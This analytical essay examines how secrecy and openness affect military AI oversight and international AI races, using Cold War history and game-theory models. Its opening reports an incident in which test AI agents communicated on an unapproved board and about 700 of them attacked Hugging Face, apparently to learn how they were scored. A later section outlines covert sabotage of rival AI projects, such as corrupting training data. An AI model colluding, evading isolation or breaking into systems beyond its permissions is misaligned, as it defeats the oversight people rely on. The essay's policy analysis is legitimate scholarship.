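A civilian failure in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn when the companies involved disclose what happened. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had been testing the agents' hacking skill. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. Fortune reported that two outside groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the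 same day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Researchers elsewhere can use these findings to check, for example, whether other agents find ways to communicate and whether hiding the scoring rules encourages break-ins. Politicians could respond too, and Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry.

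OpenAI deserves some credit for letting others publish, but it could hardly have kept the attack quiet. The victim, another company, had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. If a military model misbehaves inside a classified network, there may be no outside victim to report it.

There seems to be no public account of a military AI failure in this much detail. Officials talk more readily about how quickly they adopt AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), one told reporters that the Pentagon had recently started using a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. That is far quicker than the 30 days Hegseth had asked for, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the model makes mistakes in military work. The lack of detailed public accounts could mean that the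 systems are reliable or that their failures are secret. The analysts of 1960 had much the same problem when they had no sightings of missiles and did not know what to conclude from that.

### The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–50

Legislators and voters are supposed to decide whether a programme should exist at all, but secrecy may keep them from knowing that anyone is considering it.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, reviewed its whole programme. It had to consider whether to make an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. It sought advice from its General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers. According to *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant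 and colleagues, 1952), the committee's legal role was to advise on scientific and technical matters.

Eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949 under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They heard from the Counsellor of the State Department, the commission's head of intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other officers. The committee reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the members would endorse such an effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

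Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb without conditions. They argued that its power had no inherent limit, so it could become "a weapon of genocide". They did not think an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from starting one. If the Soviet Union did build the bomb and use it, they argued, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the bomb just as strongly, but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

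The five commissioners then disagreed in their memorandum to President Truman, published with a covering letter by their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Lilienthal and two others opposed developing the bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about international controls and, if that failed, to build the bomb, provided the defence establishment agreed. Dean objected that publicly renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

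Both sides had serious arguments, but very few people heard them. Members of a congressional subcommittee had visited the laboratories and come away enthusiastic, and some scientists had become what the commissioners called "missionaries" for the project. The public had no official account of the choice. Scientists outside government were already publicly discussing a closely related question. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) of 30 November published proposals for changing the American position on international control of atomic energy, a policy that some of the commissioners hoped to revive.

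By this point, secrecy was protecting little. The commissioners told Truman that the general principles of the bomb were so well known, including to the Soviet Union, that discussing them in public would release no secrets. The advisory committee wanted to declassify enough for a public statement. The statement would name deuterium, a form of hydrogen, as the main source of energy and describe the destruction the bomb would cause, but leave out how to ignite it.

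All five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought public discussion of the hydrogen bomb was unavoidable and desirable. They warned that if President Truman did not supply the facts, people would argue from conjecture, leaks and inflammatory speeches. Truman gave the public no official explanation until 31 January 1950, when he announced that he had decided to continue work on the bomb.

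An open debate might well have ended the same way, because the Soviet test had made restraint look risky and Lilienthal complained that Americans put far too much faith in atomic weapons. But whether to build a weapon that could kill whole populations was not a technical question. A technical committee ended up debating genocide and world opinion because few other bodies knew the weapon was being considered.

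### Arguing from leaks

In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, testified in secret about Soviet missiles to two Senate bodies that Lyndon Johnson chaired. Johnson wanted to know why the threat seemed to have shrunk. The previous defence secretary had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor now denied that there was a gap, because the agencies had begun to estimate what Soviet leaders intended to build instead of what they could build. Dulles said that about a fifth of Soviet tests had failed after launch. When a senator pressed him about failures before launch, he replied that the sources were highly sensitive and revealed little about them. The senators remained sceptical. Because they could not examine the evidence, they could not easily tell whether the lower estimate reflected better intelligence or a convenient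 change of method.

The public had even less information. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that someone leaked the Air Force's estimate to Congress and that the missile gap became a major issue in the 1960 election. Three or four weeks after taking office, in a conversation he thought was off the record, he told reporters that there was a gap but that it favoured the United States. Republicans, perhaps joking, demanded a rerun of the election.

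In 2026 a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, gave the public a similarly partial view of military AI. Hegseth and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had fallen out in public over restrictions the company tried to place on military use of its models. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest defence contractors, ordering them to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the order for the time being.

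The argument over the ban revealed uses that the government would not normally disclose. According to ChinaTechNews, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, kept using Anthropic's products despite the ban. Its senior officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, one of the company's most powerful models. Current and former officials also said that tests were under way to see whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. One official who had recently left called shutting it down "unilateral disarmament".

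Legislators could now ask about a use of AI that they might otherwise not have heard of, but they had learned of it from people with a stake in the outcome. NSA officials who wanted to keep Mythos had more reason to explain how useful it was than to describe its mistakes. The Air Force's missile estimate had reached Congress in much the same way. The quarrel also made public the dispute over limits on military use, but not the limits that the armed forces apply in practice.

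Suppliers may not speak up about the risks either. In August 2026 the administration told the largest AI companies that it would review new models before release, but exempted open models, which users can modify. An executive at one company thought the exemption made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous, but spoke to reporters only anonymously for fear of angering officials.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap between insiders and the public. It draws on 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies racing to build advanced AI. Companies in the games tended to emphasise safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and governments usually reacted late. The facilitators concluded that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed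 picture of what is happening. This conclusion is their impression from games, so it is much weaker evidence than the Cold War records.

### Officials cut off from their colleagues

Secrecy can also keep evidence from critics inside a government. During the missile gap, the Air Force had a long list of suspected Soviet ICBM deployment sites, which it shared with few people outside the service. In early 1960 it used this material to defend its high forecasts before the board that approved intelligence estimates. The interagency committee of missile specialists had not seen the evidence, and its chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request it from his own service.

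The committee's working group then assessed about 95 possible launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range everyone already knew about. It rated none as probable and four as possible, and found the rest undetermined, doubtful or negative. The CIA later wrote that the agencies had shared all their evidence during these years. They may have done so eventually, but the Air Force's list suggests that they sometimes took sides before sharing it.

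In a more extreme case that McNamara described, President Eisenhower appointed a group of four-star officers to study what would happen in a nuclear war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. They found no situation in which NATO could use nuclear weapons first without the destruction of the Soviet Union, western Europe and the United States. This finding was so devastating that they produced only one copy of the report, which the president and later McNamara could read, but almost nobody else could.

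NATO's strategy at the time was to answer even a small Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear assault. In 1962 McNamara proposed relying much more on conventional forces, and the allies argued for five years before accepting a diluted version. Most of the ministers who opposed him had presumably never seen the officers' report. However, McNamara said that anyone could have reached the same result in two hours on the back of an envelope. The main effect of secrecy was therefore to keep critics of the strategy from quoting four senior officers who agreed with them.

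The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose two classified programmes adapt the same commercial model, one to plan supplies and the other to choose targets. The supply staff discover that the model produces plausible but false figures when a data feed fails. If they cannot tell the targeting staff, or do not know that the other programme exists, the targeting staff may discover the fault during an operation.

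### How far secrecy can be defended

One defence of secrecy is that publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. Even admitting a failure without explaining it can help them. If an army reports that its drones missed most of their targets in a certain week, the enemy learns that whatever it did that week worked.

A government can usually withhold the dangerous details and still let people discuss the risk. In 1949 the advisory committee proposed disclosing how destructive the hydrogen bomb would be while keeping the method of igniting it secret. Delaying publication can also help. OpenAI, for example, published its findings more than a month after it had moved to contain its agents. A military flaw may take much longer to fix, particularly if it affects equipment already in the field. Some reports might therefore have to wait for years, but that is a poor reason to keep them secret forever.

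Governments can also argue that experts with security clearances can debate the risks in private. The hydrogen bomb decision partly supports them, since Oppenheimer's committee was outspoken. The missile gap suggests that such experts can still misjudge a threat when their information is poor. In August 1959 a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft noticed that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 missile tests since the previous November, fewer than the 20 to 30 the panel had expected. It correctly concluded that there was no crash programme, but it still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. When the panel met again in September 1961, with mostly new members, it had satellite photographs and put the number of working launch pads at no more than 25.

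Private debate also depends heavily on whoever runs it. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* describes a 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. He testified that his committee had not known the views of its absent ninth member, Glenn Seaborg. A lawyer then produced a letter that Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer two weeks before the committee's 1949 meeting. Oppenheimer may have forgotten the letter, but in a public debate somebody else would probably have remembered Seaborg's views.

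Experts with security clearances are therefore a reasonable substitute for public discussion of how well a system works, if they see all the test results and do not depend on the programme for money. They are a much poorer substitute for public discussion of whether the state should have the system at all, because a president can overrule them, as Truman did, without the public knowing that they objected.

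The last objection is that public alarm can intensify a race, as it clearly did after Sputnik. In 2026, when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, some people in the Trump administration and elsewhere replied, "What about China?" John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". If the government announced that China had taken the lead, many Americans would surely want to go faster.

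The missile gap is a weak example of the danger of disclosure, because boasts and leaked estimates caused the alarm, and accurate information showed that it was unfounded. The Soviet atomic test is a better example, because that news was both frightening and true. But Lilienthal and his colleagues thought the public had taken Truman's announcement of the test well enough to make it a good precedent for discussing the hydrogen bomb. The push for an immediate programme came largely from scientists and members of Congress who already had access to the secrets.

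## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Knowing a rival's position could make a race to build advanced AI safer or more dangerous, depending on what each state learns. American fears of a missile gap faded in 1961 because satellites had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had. If the photographs had shown 500 launchers, the United States would have had a better reason to hurry.

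Likewise, an AI developer that learns it is far ahead has time for safety tests that it might skip if it learned that a rival was close behind. Several researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out which effect is stronger.

### A race that careless teams can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

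Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that gave up 0.1 of safety would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would add a 10 per cent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

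If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win without reducing safety.

If both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between them. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.75, the weaker team can win with a level just under 0.45. That gives it a chance of success of almost 45 per cent, which is better than losing and getting nothing. So the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3. The weaker team could then win only by taking no precautions at all, which would make a disaster certain, so it gives up. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

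The stronger team wins in each of the races below, but the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know.

| Capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 80% | 70% |

Openness makes the first race far more dangerous and the second completely safe. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk in this case rises with knowledge, from zero when neither team knows anything to 1/3 when each team knows its own capability and 5/12 when both know everything.

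When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, two teams close in capability are enough for a risky race, however strong they are. Two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability, and the difference grows with µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Under the formulas, however, secrecy is not always safer.

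| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more, openness is safer. The paper's conclusion that more information increases the risk is therefore too broad if it is meant to compare private and public knowledge.

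Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the other two settings, but no government can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 came close to it, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. States now know much more about what their own laboratories can do, so the practical choice is whether to share that knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. This is a large concession, since an agreement could take the teams out of the race altogether.

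### When luck matters

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but added luck. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, the winner is decided by a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, as in the earlier model.

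If two states are evenly matched and one lowers its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 55 per cent when *m* is 2, and to 88 per cent when *m* is 20. Cutting corners is therefore much more tempting in the second race. Under the model's assumptions, two states that know they are evenly matched will each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they take full precautions when *m* is 2, but their safety level falls to 0.56 when *m* is 4 and to 0.11 when *m* is 20.

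Luck therefore removes most of the danger of knowing that a rival is close, but it removes less of the danger from a weak state that is guessing about its rival. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution and so takes fewer precautions, whatever the states know about each other. This case is probably more realistic for AI, since a laboratory in second place can still lose control of a dangerous model.

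Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939–40, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is safer early on, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is safer near the end.

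This advice is awkward because rivals that become secretive near the end may look as if they are preparing to win. It also requires governments to know how decisive the race is, and for frontier AI decisiveness could be high or low. Developers can plan their compute fairly well, which suggests it is high, but competitors have often caught up with leading models within months, so being ahead at one moment is weak evidence of who will win. A government that believes exaggerated claims of certain and rapid progress may cut corners on safety without gaining anything.

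The paper's historical evidence is thin, with only one case for each combination of large or small gaps and public or private knowledge. The space race, for example, is its case of a small gap that both sides could see, and the ICBM race of the 1950s is its case of a large gap with private information. But the United States was behind in ICBMs only briefly and mostly just believed it was. Also, the main danger in that race was nuclear war, whereas the model is about accidents during development.

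### Four things to be open about

Both models concern openness about capabilities, but a state can also share its science, its goals or its safety methods. In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom argued that openness about goals and safety methods was probably good. He thought openness about science and source code, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race so close that the winner would have no time for any precaution that caused a delay.

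The two-team model roughly shows why the differences matter. The table sets enmity to 1 and µ to 2, and the assumed effects are only illustrations.

| Openness about | Assumed effect | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Each team learns the other's capability | Rises from 33% to 42% |
| Science | The gap between the teams halves | Rises from 42% to 67% |
| Goals | Enmity halves | Falls from 42% to 23% |
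| Safety methods | Each precaution costs half as much speed | Falls from 42% to 23% |

Openness about goals makes a race safer only if the goals are reassuring and the rival believes them, and a rival has little reason to believe them on a government's word alone. Safety methods are easier to check, because another laboratory can try them on its own models. But some of them also have military uses, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would also make it a better weapon.

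Sharing science may be worthwhile if the leader gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when being first brings large rewards, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two. Helping the laggard with a risky technology, however, could bring the danger forward. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use such a technology until it has caught up with the leader.

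### What turns one game into the other

In the models so far, every state races and chooses only how much care to take. If states can also decline to race, the most useful thing to know about a rival may be whether it is racing.

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner total dominance. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack to prevent this, that the developer might lose control of the system, or that the few people who controlled it might overthrow their own democracy. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody races, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

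In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. If good evidence cut the second figure to 5 per cent, the United States would hold back, even though it had learned nothing about the quality of Chinese AI.

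They also argue that the evidence need not be perfect. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 1/9.

This makes being left behind only one point worse than a race between equals, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to about 72 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race between equals may also end in conquest or catastrophe. If such a race is worth −15, the required confidence falls to about 38 per cent. Evidence of restraint helps in all these cases, but how much evidence a state needs depends on values that nobody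 can measure.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, set out a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either hurries, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. Whether hurrying pays when the rival does not depends on which is larger,

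(0.5 − x)(A − B) or c.

Let *A* be 100, *B* 40 and *x* 0.2. If one country hurries and its rival does not, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain worth 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers it by 30, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. The report calls this a coordination game, and it works like a trust dilemma.

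Which of the two games applies therefore depends on whether the shared danger outweighs the advantage of hurrying. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that it does, while the RAND report leaves the question open.

Under the RAND payoffs, a country should keep to the normal pace when the chance that its rival will do so exceeds 18 ÷ *c*. This threshold is 60 per cent when *c* is 30 and 20 per cent when *c* is 90. When *c* is 10, the threshold is 180 per cent, so no evidence of the rival's restraint could be enough.

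Evidence about the danger might still help, because it can raise decision-makers' estimates of *c*. The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and assess it the same way, but real governments may not. If one puts the danger at 30 and the other at 10, the second will hurry regardless, and the first will hurry too if it knows what the second believes. A government that has found a serious fault in its own AI may therefore have a reason to show its rival the evidence, even though it would rather hide the fault.

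Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and countries benefit more from caution in the meantime. A country can then punish a rival that speeds up by speeding up itself, but only if it notices the rival's change of pace. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that accounting for risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

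### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state could threaten to wreck a rival's AI project instead of trusting the rival to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear "mutual assured destruction". Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had previously warned Washington about Chinese AI. In this paper, they and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argue that an American project to monopolise superintelligence would be a mistake because China would not wait for it to succeed.

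The threat has several levels. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then sabotage it covertly, for example by getting an insider to corrupt the training data or by hacking the software so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would be a last resort.

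Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and will hold back any state that tries to dominate the others. A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

This kind of deterrence depends on seeing what a rival is doing. A state that cannot tell whether a rival is using a data centre to seek dominance or to run a busy chatbot service may attack the wrong site or notice the right one too late. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also want each side to state which actions would provoke which responses, and to put large data centres far from cities.

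They point out that training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. But a government whose most important training run had just failed because of an ordinary fault might also blame a rival that had done nothing. OpenAI needed about a week in July 2026 to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and two hostile governments in a crisis might not wait that long.

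Three RAND researchers examined the proposal in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Two of them have since helped develop strategies that rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This would include making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces.

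Resilience could reduce how much a country needs to know about its rival. In the RAND game, suppose that preparation makes coming second less harmful, raising *B* from 40 to 70. Hurrying is then worth only 9 points, and with a shared danger of 30, a country needs 30 per cent confidence in its rival instead of 60. But if the same preparation also halves the shared danger, the figure returns to 60 per cent, because a country that expects to survive a disaster has less reason to avoid one. Resilience therefore encourages restraint most when it protects a country against a rival's success rather than against its own carelessness.

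### More open or more hidden?

A threat of sabotage gives different states opposite reasons to be open. Suppose a project is worth 100 if it survives, and hiding it costs 10. The chances of sabotage below are invented.

| Project | Sabotaged if open | Sabotaged if hidden | Worth if open | Worth if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary services | 5% | 30% | 95 | 60 |
| Bid for dominance | 80% | 30% | 20 | 60 |

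The state with an ordinary project invites inspectors in, while the state making a bid for dominance hides its project. But once harmless projects are open, the rival will suspect any project that is hidden. If the rival can find hidden projects and therefore sabotages them 80 per cent of the time, a hidden bid is worth only 10, and hiding is no longer worthwhile. The threat of sabotage then encourages openness, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope. If the rival cannot find hidden projects, the threat mainly leads states to hide dangerous projects more carefully.

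The largest training sites are hard to hide, but *The Manhattan Trap* warns that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less compute.

A state may also have reasons to keep an ordinary project closed to inspectors. An inspection that shows a data centre is harmless may also reveal which cooling pump to attack if relations get worse. A state might accept that risk if it expects its rival to remain peaceful, but then it has less need of the inspection.

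In the two-team race, a large and visible lead is the safest situation, because the laggard gives up and the leader can be careful, but in the sabotage model such a lead provokes an attack. Two rivals that know they are close have less reason to attack each other, since each still hopes to win, but they have the most reason to neglect safety. Revealing the gap can therefore reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the risk of war, or the reverse. A state deciding what to reveal would need to know whether its rival was more likely to cause an accident or a war.

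| Model | What openness does | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Sharing capabilities often raises the danger, but can lower it when enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot | The highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Sharing capabilities lowers the danger when luck matters and raises it when a small lead is decisive | Enmity is high, and both states know how decisive the race is |
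| Bostrom | Openness about goals and safety methods probably helps, while sharing science or code may tighten the race | A close race leaves no time for precautions that cause delay |
| *The IAEA Solution* | Sharing some discoveries can persuade a laggard to give up a dangerous technology | When the prize is large, the gap has to be a suitable size |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Even imperfect evidence of restraint can stop a race | Racing is so dangerous that both states prefer mutual restraint |
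| Abraham and colleagues | Evidence of restraint helps only if the shared danger outweighs the advantage of hurrying | Both countries have the same information and assess it in the same way |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivals can detect a bid for dominance and leave ordinary projects alone | Sabotage works, hidden projects can be found, and attacks do not lead to war |

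## How much openness an arms agreement needs

Inspections that reassure a rival can also expose secrets to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this transparency-security tradeoff is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that it helps an attack.

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, though rivals could often reach the same outcome more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting foreigners look wherever they liked. They ask why states refuse to do that.

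### A floor and a ceiling

In their model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A either offers to settle its disputes with B or acts against B, for instance by invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. B chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in new arms, which costs money and may take several attempts. If B stays closed, A must rely on spies and satellites. If B opens up, A is more likely to notice an investment, but it may also learn things that would help it fight B.

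Under a deal, B does not arm and A offers it better terms in return. If future gains count as much as present ones, a deal without inspectors requires

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of investment produces new arms, and *t* is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves, *G* is what B gains from the new arms instead of facing punishment, and *k* is the cost of investing. The left side is the reward B risks, multiplied by the chance that B loses it. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. A needs a better chance of detecting such an investment if B can arm quickly or if the new arms would greatly change the balance of power.

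An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement limits how much inspections can reveal. If A learned too much about B's forces, it would gain more by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the deal. B would expect this and refuse to let inspectors in.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, however fast B could arm. With perfect monitoring, A would see cheating as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. The obstacle is that inspectors also learn other things about B.

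A simpler example, made up for illustration and not taken from their model, shows how narrow the gap between floor and ceiling can be. Suppose inspection catches cheating with probability *t*, and a state gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if it is caught. Cheating does not pay if 3(1 − *t*) is less than 6*t*, so *t* must exceed 1/3. Suppose also that inspection exposes secrets worth 10*t* and that avoiding an arms race is worth 4. The inspected state then accepts only if *t* is below 0.4. A deal is therefore possible only if the probability of detection is between about 33 and 40 per cent. The table varies these assumptions.

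| Assumption | *t* must exceed | *t* must stay below | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 40% | Yes |
| Exposure costs 20*t* | 33% | 20% | No |
| Exposure costs 20*t*, but only above the 20% that satellites catch anyway | 33% | 40% | Yes |
| Undetected cheating gains 6 | 50% | 40% | No |
| Getting caught costs only 1 | 75% | 40% | No |
| Avoiding the race is worth 8 | 33% | 80% | Yes |

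More inspection can save an arms agreement that would otherwise fail, but so can any one of better satellites, harsher punishment for violations or greater fear of an arms race.

### Saddam's palaces and Soviet silos

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to check that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed the inspectors. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams.

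The worst disputes concerned places that held both kinds of secret. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

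The recordings are good evidence that the tradeoff shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without it the two sides would have made a deal and avoided the war. That is harder to accept, since the United States wanted Saddam gone and he meant to restart his programmes.

Their comparison of two American-Soviet negotiations is clearer. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections, but the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. According to an online appendix by Coe and Vaynman, American officials privately concluded that inspections of American factories would not be in their interest either. In 1972 the two countries did agree to limit missiles, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and relied on satellites to check compliance. The limits applied to launchers, such as silos, because satellites could see those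 but could not reliably see the missiles.

The arms races in all the cases studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the tradeoff caused.

### Telling weapons from tools

Satellites may be only part of the explanation for SALT I. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that Soviet rockets had also changed. In 1962 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so a limit on missiles would have required inspecting the space programme. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart.

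Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's "Dual Use Deception" (2023) compares technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a widely used technology will probably learn about much more than the treaty covers.

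| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
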